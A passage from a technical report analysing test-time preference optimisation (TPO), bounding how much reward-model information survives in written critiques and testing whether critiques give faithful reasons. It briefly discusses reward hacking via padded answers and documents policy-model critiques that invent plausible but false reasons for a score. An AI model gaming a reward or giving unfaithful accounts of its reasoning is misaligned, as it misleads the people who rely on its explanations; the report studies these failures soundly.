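where $\pi_\tau$ is the policy of writer $\tau$ and $P(\tau \mid h)$ is the probability that the earlier answers came from that writer.

Suppose a model's training data comes from two writers. A careful one wrote 10% of it and passes the threshold half the time, while a careless one wrote 90% and passes 5% of the time. The model's first answer then has a 9.5% chance of passing. Because the careful writer is ten times as likely to pass, putting one accepted answer in the prompt raises the next answer's chance to about 29%, and putting in two raises it to about 46%. This improvement requires no advice, because the accepted answers make the model more likely to write like the careful writer.

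Best-of-N can't benefit from this because it starts from the same query every time. To find the single best answer, it needs a number of samples roughly equal to one divided by the probability of that answer. Call this number $M$, and let $M^\star$ be the corresponding number for the writer most likely to produce the best answer. Yu and colleagues prove that no method of this sequential kind can guarantee success with fewer than $M^\star$ samples. In a version that waits until it has collected enough good answers before putting any in the prompt, the filtered method needs about

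$$M^\star + \sqrt{\bar{n}\,(M - M^\star)}$$

samples, leaving out logarithmic factors, where $\bar{n}$ is the number needed to collect those good answers. If $M$ is 10,000 and both $M^\star$ and $\bar{n}$ are 100, this comes to about 1,100 samples instead of 10,000. When $M$ is no larger than $\bar{n}$, the method has no advantage over best-of-N, so it should help mainly with hard problems.

The proof also requires any answer above the threshold to be distinctly more likely to come from the best writer than from any other. A reward model that gives high scores to padded answers would violate this condition, and the filter would then fill the prompt with padded answers, which would encourage more padding. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of reward hacking.

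Yu and colleagues tested the method with two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking, on four sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. The prompt held at most three accepted answers. The filtered method was more accurate than best-of-N and than a version that added recent answers to the prompt without filtering them. On MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, its lead lasted or grew as the number of samples increased, while on the other three sets the simpler methods gradually caught up. It also stayed ahead when every method was stopped at the time best-of-N finished, so its advantage doesn't depend on extra time. They reported these gains in charts, without exact figures.

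In the main experiments, once the prompt contained earlier answers, it also told the model to criticise them in two or three bullet points before solving the problem again. The results therefore reflect both good examples and self-criticism, which makes it harder to isolate the critique's effect. The unfiltered version received the same instruction and did worse than the filtered method, so self-criticism alone can't explain that difference, but it may explain part of the filtered method's lead over best-of-N.

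Yu and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 without the instruction, presenting the earlier solutions only as extra context that might contain errors. The filtered method still beat both alternatives. This is the clearest evidence that good answers can help without any critique, but it covers one model and one benchmark, and the correct answers were short and easy to check.

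They also tested a ranking rule that put the three highest-scoring answers so far in the prompt, with no minimum score. Accuracy on MATH-500 was lower than with the threshold, especially when there were few samples. If most of the answers are bad, the top three can still be wrong, and the model then repeats their mistakes. TPO may have the same problem, because it always revises the best answer available, however low its score.

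### When details help

Critiques should help most when they are certain to be correct. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and programs that check solutions without error. The experiment reduced the feedback in stages. At first the program listed either every error or only the first one, and then it reported only that the answer was wrong. In the last stage it gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original question again until an answer passed.

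On 100 Game of 24 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 38% when told what its expression equalled and 36% when told only that the expression was wrong. With no feedback, it solved 28% in 15 attempts and 42% in 25. The extra attempts are reasonable because prompts without a growing history take much less computation to process. Detailed feedback didn't help with graph colouring either, where simply asking again worked slightly better than giving any kind of feedback. An earlier paper, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), had reached the same conclusion about graph colouring.

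Planning how to stack blocks was the exception. GPT-4 solved 87% of these problems when the program identified the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong and 72% with 25 attempts and no feedback. If a plan fails at one identifiable step, describing that step shows the model what to repair. The benefit disappeared when the researchers disguised the same kind of problem with unfamiliar words, perhaps because GPT-4 could no longer infer what the error implied.

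Studies of training also find some value in written critiques beyond the score. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) found that models that learned from written critiques did better than models that learned from a sentence giving only the verdict. *CriticGen* (2026) found that leaving reasons or suggestions out of a critic's training lowered its success at refining answers by one or two points.

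A critique seems most valuable when it identifies a specific fault that the model can fix. The critics in TPO have no checking program to find such faults.

### The closest test and the missing one

*Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza et al., 2025) came closest to removing the critique from a procedure like TPO. Its method also keeps the best and worst answers so far. It puts both into the prompt with a general instruction to improve on the best and avoid the mistakes of the worst. A second version adds a written critique from a judge model, so comparing the two versions shows what the critique contributes.

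The task was to have Gemini 1.5 Flash turn a rough sketch of a web page into working code. The table shows how closely the generated page's layout matched the target. Every method except Self-Refine also used this score to guide selection.

| Pages generated | Self-Refine | Best-of-N | Best and worst pages in prompt | The same, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.51 | 21.45 | 24.78 | 24.66 |
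| 4 | 19.97 | 24.02 | 25.97 | 26.61 |
| 6 | 19.89 | 25.75 | 26.75 | 27.95 |

With two pages, the critique added nothing, and with six it added 1.2 points. The paper says the judge adds an extra two to four points after only two iterations, but these scores don't support that. Showing the model its best and worst pages beat best-of-N by 3.3 points with two pages and by one point with six. The critique's advantage with six pages also didn't carry over to the two measures that weren't used for selection. Text placement scored 24.99 with the critique and 24.91 without it, and image placement scored 19.01 and 19.12.

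Chakraborty and colleagues also reduced the randomness of sampling almost to zero. Best-of-N then drew nearly the same page each time, so it stalled at a layout score of about 21.9. The version with the best and worst pages reached about 26, and its progress must have come from the changing prompt.

The critique added little, even though it had several advantages that TPO's lacks. It came from a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which apparently had access to the target page and sometimes suggested code. It required extra calls, although each critique was under 200 tokens, compared with more than 2,000 for each page. The prompt contained only the first 200 to 300 tokens of the best and worst pages, so the critique could also describe parts that the model would otherwise not have seen. However, a layout score measured against a known target is very different from a preference score, and a critique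 might matter more for advice or explanations, where there are many ways to improve an answer.

The same comparison is still missing for TPO. The policy model would receive the chosen and rejected responses, labelled as such, and rewrite the better one directly. Leaving out the critique and the instructions removes two calls per round, so this version could write seven rewrites per round instead of five and still make 19 calls in total. A second version would also give the model the two scores. A third would keep the critique but swap the labels before the policy model writes it, to test whether the critique must explain the right preference or only prompt another attempt. All versions should use the same reward model and the same first answers, and they should be compared on accuracy, length-controlled win rates and human ratings instead of the reward that guides the rewriting.

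## How much of the reward's information survives in the critique?

Very little of the reward's information can survive in the critique. In the first round of TPO, at the default width of five, the critique can contain at most 4.3 bits of information from the reward model's scores. The policy model generates the rest of the critique from the two answers and its own criteria for a good answer.

### From preference to rewrite

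People's preferences go through five conversions before they affect a revised answer, and something can get lost at each one.

The first conversion turns judgements into scores. A labeller may prefer an answer because it is accurate, polite or short, but the reward model's training data records only the ranking. Very different answers can therefore get the same score. In an example from *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos might both receive a reward of 0.8. The score also combines different labellers' judgements, so a middling score could mean that they all found the answer mediocre or that they disagreed.

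Next, the program keeps only the best and worst answers, discarding the middle candidates and the size of the gap between the two scores. The runner-up might have been a more useful comparison than the worst answer, since the difference between a fairly good answer and the best one is closer to the improvement needed in the next version.

In Li and colleagues' case study on finding water in the desert, one idea from the rejected response appears in the critique but is lost in the revision instructions. The rejected response is a single sentence that recommends digging a hole or collecting morning dew. The chosen response covers five methods but leaves out dew, the only idea unique to the rejected response. The critique mentions dew and concedes that it can work in some situations, but the revision instructions and the final answer omit it.

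The instructions also include advice that didn't come from the comparison, such as citing sources. The rewrite doesn't cite any, so the last conversion, from instructions to rewrite, also loses information.

### An upper limit in bits

The number of possible pairs limits how much information the scores can contribute to a critique. The calculation below is this report's own, not the TPO paper's.

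One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and picking one of $M$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 M$ bits. The scores affect the critique only through the choice of a chosen and a rejected response. Any of the N answers can be the best and any of the other N − 1 can be the worst, so the first critique contains at most

$$\log_2 N(N-1)$$

bits from the reward model. For a width of five there are 20 possible pairs, which gives 4.3 bits. For a width of 20 there are 380, which gives 8.6 bits.

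In the second round, at a width of five, the cache holds ten answers. The previous winner already beat the other four old answers, so the new chosen response has six candidates: that winner and the five rewrites. By the same reasoning, the rejected response also has six. Of the 36 combinations, five would make the same rewrite both best and worst, which is impossible if there are no ties. The choice among the remaining 31 conveys at most $\log_2 31$, or about 5 bits. Ideally, every rewrite scores higher than the old rejected response. In that case only the chosen response can change, and the limit falls to 2.6 bits.

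The two critiques in a default run can therefore contain at most 9.3 bits from the scores. After the last rewrites, the program uses the scores again to choose which answer to return, which adds at most 2.6 bits outside the critiques. The total is at most 11.9 bits, compared with 3.9 for best-of-N with the same number of answers (15). So TPO can use more information from the reward model than selection alone does, even though each critique receives little of it.

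The scores themselves could supply more information. Five answers can be ranked in 120 ways, so a complete ranking conveys up to 6.9 bits. If scores have one decimal place and span ten points, each has about 100 possible values, and five of them could convey up to 33 bits.

Because a language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, a single token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, according to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a paper on communication between language models. Ordinary text conveys much less per token. Still, the scores' entire contribution to both critiques would fit in one token, while the critique in the desert example has nearly 200 words.

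Even 4.3 bits is more than the policy model can learn from the labels "chosen" and "rejected". Of those bits, 3.3 specify which two of the five answers the program picked, and the policy model never sees the other three. Once it has the two texts, the labels add at most one bit, telling it which one won. If the model could have guessed the winner with 95% confidence, the labels add only about 0.29 bits on average. It probably could have in the robotics example, where one answer lists five universities and the other names only MIT.

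Comparing the best answer with the worst gives the critic plenty to write about, but it also makes the winner easy to guess. Because the two robotics answers differ in several ways, the labels don't show which difference mattered. Comparing two answers that differ only in layout would show whether layout mattered.

Even a few bits of information about the reward can help a lot. If the policy model has no information on whether the reward model scores brief or thorough answers higher, one well-chosen comparison could settle it, and the policy model can then use its existing ability to write in that style.

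### Why a better critic cannot recover the rest

A critique written only from the scores cannot contain more information about the truth than the scores do, however capable the critic is. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to language models that send each other messages. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $C$ the full context available to one model, and $M$ a message written from that context. Then

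$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reasoning behind the consequence for accuracy is simple. Anyone who has $C$ can write the message $M$ themselves and then do whatever a reader of $M$ would have done. The reader of $M$ therefore can't have a lower error rate than the best possible reader of $C$.

In TPO, the scores $S$ determine the pair $P$, and the policy model writes the critique $K$ from the pair. Let $A$ stand for the query and the sampled answers, and $W$ for the policy model's weights. The same theorem gives

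$$I(S;K \mid A,W) \le I(S;P \mid A,W) \le \log_2 N(N-1).$$

The limit is conditioned on the symbols after the vertical bar, so it applies only to what the critique gains from the scores. The rest of the critique comes from the answers and from what the policy model had already learned about quality. Its training text taught it a great deal about what people like, so its critique may well agree with the reward model on many points.

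Two policy models could therefore write quite different critiques of the same pair. Little information is lost if the reward model's preferences are ordinary, because the policy model can fill in the reasons from its own preferences. An unusual preference is harder to convey. If a company trained a reward model to favour blunt, two-sentence replies, the policy model could infer this only as far as the pairs showed it, and would otherwise keep recommending examples and references. The reward model would still score blunt rewrites higher, but that would help only if some rewrites happened to be blunt.

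The inequality doesn't limit how useful a critique can be, because it doesn't account for the work of extracting information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and a training algorithm. Both are short to describe, so classical information theory implies that the trained system contains hardly any information. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, concerns what a model learns from training data, so it applies to critiques only by analogy. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the more conservative view that extra computation can improve access to information but can't add to what the inputs contain.

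A critique can make information already in the answers easier for the model to use. For example, the texts already show that one answer covers five universities and the other covers one, but the model is more likely to act on this difference in later calls once the critique states it.

Tran and Kiela similarly allow that a well-organised message may serve a model better than the full material if the model uses long contexts poorly. In their experiments on questions that require combining several facts, single models generally matched or outperformed teams of models given the same number of thinking tokens. At 500 tokens, average accuracy was 39.0% for single models and 37.6% for teams that worked through a question in sequence. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but Tran and Kiela set that result aside because the budget was too small for useful reasoning. *PACE* (2026), another study of multi-agent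 systems, lists two conditions for the argument to hold in practice: the total budget must be the same, and the single model must not get worse as its context grows.

TPO doesn't meet the first condition, because writing a critique takes extra computation, which may well improve the answer. But that computation can't add any information about what the reward model prefers.

### When text is richer than a number

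Other researchers stress the opposite point, that text can convey far more than a score. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, make the case with rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a description before it loses too much. Let $R$ be the reward for a piece of reasoning and $Z$ the guidance that would correct it. Then

$$I(R;Z) \le H(R),$$

where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward, the average amount of information it carries. A reward that is either 0 or 1 has an entropy of at most one bit, which is far too little to identify one error among many.

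A critique can carry much more information than a score and still miss the error. In one paper's example, two solvers attempt the equation $2x + 5 = 13$. One writes $2x = 13 + 5$, the other jumps straight to $x = 3$, and both steps receive a score of 0.2. The written feedback distinguishes them by noting that the first solver moved the 5 incorrectly and the second left out steps. However, the second comment overlooks the main problem, which is that the correct answer is $x = 4$.

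The inequality is correct, but it limits textual rewards as much as numerical ones. If $R$ contains at most one bit about the right correction, translating $R$ into prose can't add more. The critic in STRIDE avoids this limit because it also uses what it learned about checking reasoning from training on problems with known answers. With training otherwise the same, adding its written feedback raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 84.6%, which is good evidence that written feedback from an informed critic is valuable.

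Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) work out mathematically when written feedback makes learning faster in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, an agent tries actions and receives text about each one but never sees the reward. It discards hypotheses about the task that the feedback contradicts. The difficulty of a task depends on what they call the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which the feedback so far always leaves the next action's reward uncertain.

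They illustrate it with a mathematics problem whose solution has $L$ steps, each chosen from $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible steps. The last column of the table gives the case of five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Dimension grows at most as | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are correct | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
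| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The complete solution | 1 | 1 |

Counting bits helps explain the large gap between the first two rows. A random first attempt has one chance in 100,000 of being entirely right, so the agent can predict the verdict "wrong" almost perfectly and learns about 0.0002 bits from the verdict. The position of the first mistake is much harder to predict and conveys about half a bit.

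Xu and colleagues also prove that if feedback distinguishes between hypotheses at least as well as the reward would, then by their measure learning from it is no harder than learning from the reward. To guarantee that their algorithm learns efficiently, they assume that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. The feedback must also be related to the reward, since the agent would learn nothing from random text.

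These conditions make sense when the feedback comes from a source with access to the truth. In another of their examples, a player guesses the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each reply of "match" or "miss" conveys at most one bit. A reply that the coin seems to favour tails would convey more, but only if it came from someone who knows about the coin. Their experiments used the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where the program giving feedback has access to the whole board. The experiments compared ways of using that feedback, so they don't measure how much better text is than a score.

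In TPO, the learner writes its own feedback. The only outside information it gets is which of two answers the reward model preferred, and its explanation of that preference isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. It could give a reason that fits both answers but has nothing to do with why the reward model preferred one of them. The guarantees of Xu and colleagues therefore don't apply to TPO.

*RefineBench* (2025) shows how much outside information can help Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of the policy models that Li and colleagues used. When the model revised its answers without help, its pass rate went from 4.7% on the first attempt to 4.6% on the fifth. With written feedback, the rate reached 69.7%. Giving the model the complete grading checklist, but leaving it to judge its own answers, raised the fifth-attempt rate by 43.6 points over unaided revision. The model was evidently able to make the changes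 but didn't know which ones the graders wanted. It has to infer this from a best-worst pair, without the explicit criteria that a checklist provides.

According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost every new system for revising text or reasoning bases its critiques on an outside signal, such as the result of running code, a retrieved document or a solver's verdict. TPO's reward model is also an outside signal, but it provides very little information per round, less than most recent systems get from their signals.

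### When critiques pass through several models

Information can also be lost after a good critique is written. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* by running TextGrad on longer and longer chains of model calls. They started with a four-module system that writes programs and made it up to five times as long by adding stages, such as reformatting code, that weren't supposed to change what the code did.

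The feedback grew from about 2,000 tokens in the original system to over 32,000 in the longest one, because each stage added its own comments to those it had received. Summarising the feedback kept it short but made it vague. For example, a correction that identified an undefined variable could turn into advice to improve code quality. As stages were added, the share of modules that improved their output after receiving summarised feedback fell from 36% to 5%. With Chen and colleagues' own method, which gives each module its own critic and so doesn't need long feedback chains, the share fell only from 37% to 33%. The added stages therefore still had room to improve, and the long chain probably made the feedback ineffective.

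They model the loss with the bound

$$I(\Delta Q; G^{(k)}) \le \kappa B \alpha^k.$$

Here $\Delta Q$ is the improvement needed, $G^{(k)}$ is the feedback after $k$ rewordings, $B$ is its length in tokens, $\kappa$ is the number of useful bits a token can carry, and $\alpha$ is the share of information that survives each rewording. If $\alpha$ were 0.8, 64% would survive two rewordings and 11% would survive ten. The data-processing inequality implies only that information can't increase from one rewording to the next, so the steady exponential loss is an assumption. Chen and colleagues don't estimate $\alpha$ directly.

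TPO has only two texts between the pair and the rewrite, so the problems of long chains shouldn't affect it much. Compression still could, since its critique prompt includes an instruction for the policy model to be concise. The closest evidence is from Chen and colleagues, who used TextGrad to revise individual solutions and, in one version, limited the feedback to 100 tokens. On 500 counting problems, accuracy was 74.2% with full feedback, 68.9% with the limit, and 72.4% with no revision. On 200 graduate-level science questions, the limit reduced accuracy from 41.0% to 39.5%, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance.

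### When one critique covers several criteria

A preference score combines many qualities, such as accuracy, tone and completeness, and TPO's critic has to discuss them all in one text. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, tested how covering several criteria at once affects written feedback. They used TextGrad to improve the instructions of a judge model that rated summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In some versions, a separate model call wrote the suggestions for each criterion, while in others a single call wrote them for all four.

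Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated from 1 to 10 how closely the suggestions focused on one criterion. The average was 9.0 for separate calls and 3.7 for joint ones. Suggestions from the joint call lacked focus even when it received a separate critique for each criterion, so the detail was lost when the model merged the critiques. Using a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write the suggestions made little difference, with scores of 8.8 for separate calls and 4.2 for joint ones.

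However, part of that drop is built into the scale. A score of 10 required the suggestions to address exactly one criterion, so a text with precise advice on all four could not have earned it. Vaguer suggestions also didn't always lead to worse results. When DeepSeek models performed every step, the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings rose by 0.039 both when separate suggestions were rewritten in one joint call and when the suggestions were joint as well. Each setting had only three runs, so small differences in usefulness could have gone unnoticed.

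The revision instructions in TPO's case studies do look generic in this way. The advice on desert water, to add examples, limitations, tips and references, would suit almost any factual question. Using a separate reward model for each quality and writing a critique for each score might pass on more information. But a single rewrite would still have to combine the suggestions, and Darshan and Divekar also found a problem with combining instructions. When they put the best instruction for each criterion into one prompt, the judge's average correlation with human ratings was 0.220, compared with 0.305 when each criterion had its own prompt and 0.284 with the original generic instructions. They suspect that the longest instructions drew attention away from the shortest, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four.

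## Do critiques give the real reasons for the score?

Nobody has shown that critiques give the real reasons for the score, and TPO has no mechanism to ensure this. The reward model gives no reasons, so the policy model's explanation is a guess, and some of the explanations Li and colleagues published misdescribe the answers themselves.

### Explaining another model's choice

Leike and colleagues wanted to avoid rationalisations, which are plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. They were considering a reward model that explains its own workings. In TPO, a different model writes the explanation, and it can't inspect the reward model's calculations.

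A critique is inaccurate if its statements about the two answers are false, and unfaithful if the features it names are not the ones that raised or lowered the score. For example, if a reward model simply favours numbered lists, a critique that credits the winning robotics answer with covering five universities is accurate but unfaithful. Anyone can check accuracy by reading the answers, but checking faithfulness takes experiments on the reward model. An inaccurate critique is unlikely to be faithful, though, since an answer shouldn't lose points for leaving out something it contains.

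### Errors in the published examples

Li and colleagues printed 15 worked examples, each with the two answers, the critique, the revision instructions and a rewrite. They chose the examples as illustrations, so we can't estimate an error rate from the errors in them, but they presumably weren't looking for bad examples.

In the 2D-animation example, the policy model wrote that the rejected response lists its tools "without providing any details about their features or benefits". But all five entries describe what the tool does, such as tracking facial expressions in real time. The policy model also counted the extra tools in the chosen response as an advantage. The user had asked about AI tools, though, and the entries for three of the extra ones (Pencil2D, Krita and TVPaint) don't mention any AI feature. Every entry in the rejected response does. If the labels had been swapped, the policy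 model could have written an equally convincing critique in favour of the shorter list.

Another user asks whether British people really fell for a report that spaghetti grows on trees. According to the critique, the rejected response leaves out that the broadcast was an April Fools' Day hoax. But the rejected response describes "a fake news report on 1 April 1957", so it is missing only the words "hoax" and "April Fools' Day".

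One prompt requested a Python program about sneezing etiquette, with a dry run and clear comments. The policy model criticised the rejected program for lacking both. But that program has three explanatory comments, one more than the chosen program, and both programs end by running their function on four sample inputs. Only the chosen response has a comment containing the word "dry-run" and a closing sentence saying that it includes a dry run, and the policy model apparently accepted that description.

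The most serious error concerns image editing. The user wants an algorithm that removes spill, the tint that a green screen can leave on the subject, for any screen colour. The chosen response's algorithm finds the tinted pixels and blends them with the screen colour, which makes the tint stronger. The rejected response's algorithm subtracts the screen colour, which is crude but at least shifts the colour in the right direction. The policy model's critique listed the blending step as a strength and its absence from the rejected response as a weakness, and the rewrite copied the step unchanged. The reward model seems to have made a mistake, and the critique gave plausible reasons for it.

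The critiques give very similar reasons. In 12 of the 15, the policy model describes the chosen response as "comprehensive" or "detailed", or both. In the other three, which concern two refusals and a question about lying to a spouse, it cites extra guidance or explanation instead. These reasons could be right, since FsfairX may well reward detail. But the chosen response is also longer in at least 14 cases, and often more neatly organised, so the examples can't show which of these features raised the score. The policy model presents its reasons as a guess only in the critique about lying to a spouse, where it writes that the chosen response was "likely selected" for them.

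Critiques that credit detail tend to lead to instructions to add more, and the policy model has to supply the new facts from memory. In the spaghetti example, the instructions suggested adding a quote from someone involved. The rewrite includes an unsourced question from a viewer about whether to put a sprig of spaghetti in a tin of tomato sauce and hope for the best. In the usual account of the hoax, the BBC gave callers that advice. The rewrite about ideal weight includes two new web links. It also keeps the name "Waist-to-High Ratio" for a measure that compares waist with hips, an error the policy model had repeated in its critique. The rewritten reply to a user who asks how to "snipe" a local politician cites a violation of "our community guidelines", although neither the query nor the original answers mention any guidelines. As with the prices in the animation example, no step in the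 procedure checks these additions.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Generative reward models are language models that compare two answers in writing before giving a verdict. Developers usually train them by rewarding correct verdicts, but a guess between two answers is right half the time, so this training can also reward a worthless critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques.

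One of their examples compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The model correctly prefers the first, but its stated reason is that both are factually correct and the first is more comprehensive and better structured. The human reviewer preferred the first because the second contains historical errors. Someone revising from the model's critique will therefore add more causes instead of checking the facts, as the human critique would lead them to do.

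The researchers used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compared two answers and wrote down their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the decisive arguments in the human critique and in the model's critique and counted the matches. With $h$ human arguments, $g$ model arguments and $t$ matches, the agreement score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{g+h},$$

and a critique counts as sound if the score is above 0.5. By this measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The figure was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained for this kind of judging. On mathematics problems, by contrast, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

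The measure penalizes critiques that give several reasons. If the human gives one decisive reason and the model gives that reason plus two others, the score is $2/(3+1) = 0.5$, and the critique fails. Some of the "flawed" critiques may therefore have included the human's reason. The human's written reasons may also be incomplete, in which case a good argument that the human left out lowers the model's score.

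Wang and colleagues checked the measure against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 92% of their labels when it compared a critique's core arguments with those of the human critique, but with only 73% when it judged the critique without the human's reasons. GPT-5 mini's agreement fell from 86% to 49%, no better than chance. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a bad critique is hard to recognise without knowing the real reason.

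These percentages don't carry over directly to TPO. A generative reward model has to work out which answer won, while TPO's policy model is told in advance, which might lead it to look harder for the right reason. But it also has to explain winners it wouldn't have chosen. Wang and colleagues' percentages leave out such cases because they cover only correct verdicts, and wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques. More fundamentally, the study compared critiques with human reasons, and a reward model may prefer an answer for reasons no human would give. A critic could therefore agree perfectly with people and still be wrong about why FsfairX scored one answer higher.

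### Rewarding critics for better reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models to give better reasons. A model got nothing for a wrong verdict, a point for a correct one, and a bonus if the verdict was correct and the critique was sound. Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for pairs that had a verdict but no human critique. They kept updating this second model during training because its predictions got worse as the critiques changed.

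The training changed the critics' vocabulary. Critics trained on verdicts alone relied on words such as "comprehensive", "clear", "detailed" and "helpful". Those trained on human reasons more often wrote "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated", and they used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only critics. TPO's published critiques are much more like those of the verdict-only critics, although its policy models had no training as critics. Language models seem to write general praise when their reasons only have to fit the winning answer.

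Better reasons also led to better revisions. In one experiment, the critic trained on human reasons selected a pair of answers, and both it and the verdict-only critic commented on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer using only the comments as guidance. With comments from the critic trained on human reasons, it solved 87.2% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, compared with 82.3% for the verdict-only critic, a difference of eight problems out of 164. On MATH-500, the accuracies were 68.4% and 67.0%, respectively.

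Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, check critiques point by point. Their training data has 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict. One model learns from the human critiques to write a list of one to five points that a good critique of a particular pair should make. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under review. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the critique's score is

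$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e},$$

so a false statement costs more than an omission. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores $6/9$, or about 0.67. As in the earlier method, the score adds to the reward only if the verdict is correct. If all eight critiques sampled for a pair reach the wrong verdict, the model gets to revise one of them with the marked list in front of it, but without seeing the correct verdict.

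On a measure like the one Wang and colleagues used, 17.1% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques when Gemma3-12B was the critic, compared with 25.8% without the bonus for good critiques. A second measure split each critique into single claims and matched them one to one with the human's reasons, giving partial credit for near matches. With the bonus, agreement on this measure rose from 15.0 to 19.4 out of 100. So the critic's reasons look sound for about 83% of its correct verdicts when judged on whether they include the decisive arguments, but poor when judged on how closely all its claims match the human's. GPT-5.5 did the grading for both measures, which cover somewhat different sets of pairs.

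The *EnGRICH* critics also helped two other models improve their answers more than earlier critics did. But each critic in that test chose which two answers to revise, so some of the improvement may have come from better selection. The paper acknowledges that its point-by-point score measures quality only relative to the list of points and the checker's marks, either of which can be wrong.

Both methods need people to write down why they preferred an answer. FsfairX and Tulu provide only scores, not written reasons that could be used to train or check a critic.

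### Are textual rewards interpretable?

Li and colleagues present TPO's feedback as interpretable, unlike purely numerical scores. This is a fair claim about the revision process, because the instructions go into the prompt for the rewrite. A reader can see what the policy model was told to change and can reject a bad suggestion before it takes effect. RLHF and DPO change the model's weights and offer no comparable way to inspect and reject individual changes.

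The critique is much weaker as an account of the reward model. The paper accurately calls it the policy model's "interpretation" of the numerical feedback. A developer who wanted to know what FsfairX rewards would learn from the 15 examples that it gives high scores to comprehensive, detailed answers. None of the critiques mentions that it might favour long answers regardless of their content. The developer would most need to rule out that explanation, because much of TPO's gain on AlpacaEval disappears after correction for length. The critiques could even make matters worse, because a fluent explanation, unlike a bare score, may discourage further checking.

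The policy model's guesses may still be good on average, as long as the reward model's preferences are ordinary. A wrong reason doesn't always do harm either. The logic-puzzle prompt, for example, improved after a false critique. A user who only wants a better answer may not care whether the critique was faithful, but faithfulness matters far more to anyone who reads critiques to find faults in a reward model or to justify to someone else a choice between two answers.

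### Testing a critique by editing the answer

A more direct way to find out what a reward model responds to is to change one thing in an answer and score it again. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) developed a systematic version of this test that needs only the reward model's scores.

Their method starts from a pair of answers and a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, informativeness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o first finds the relevant words in the two answers. It then makes the chosen response worse on that attribute, or the rejected one better, changing as little else as possible. If $y_+$ is the chosen response, $y_-$ the rejected one and $y'_+$ the edited version of the chosen one, the preference flips when

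$$r(x,y'_+) < r(x,y_-).$$

An edit that flips the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the chosen response vaguer lowered its score but didn't flip the preference, while making it encourage cheating did flip it. Repeating this over many pairs of responses shows which attributes a reward model is generally most sensitive to. Jiang and colleagues tried the method on three small open reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters.

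The same idea would test TPO's critiques, with the critique supplying the attributes. Take a feature $f$ that the policy model gave as a reason for the win, remove it from the chosen response $v$, and measure the loss in reward:

$$\Delta_f = \mathcal{R}(x,v) - \mathcal{R}(x,v_{-f}).$$

Here $v_{-f}$ is the edited response. The size of the loss is more informative than whether the ranking flips, because TPO compares the best answer with the worst, and the gap can be too wide for any single edit to close. In the robotics example, the gap is 6.2 points. The critique credits the winner with listing five universities, so one edit would cut the list to one university and lengthen the remarks about it to keep the word count the same. If the score fell by four or five points, the critique's reason would be a real one. If the score barely changed after that edit, but fell sharply when the list was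 rewritten as a plain paragraph, the real reason would be the layout.

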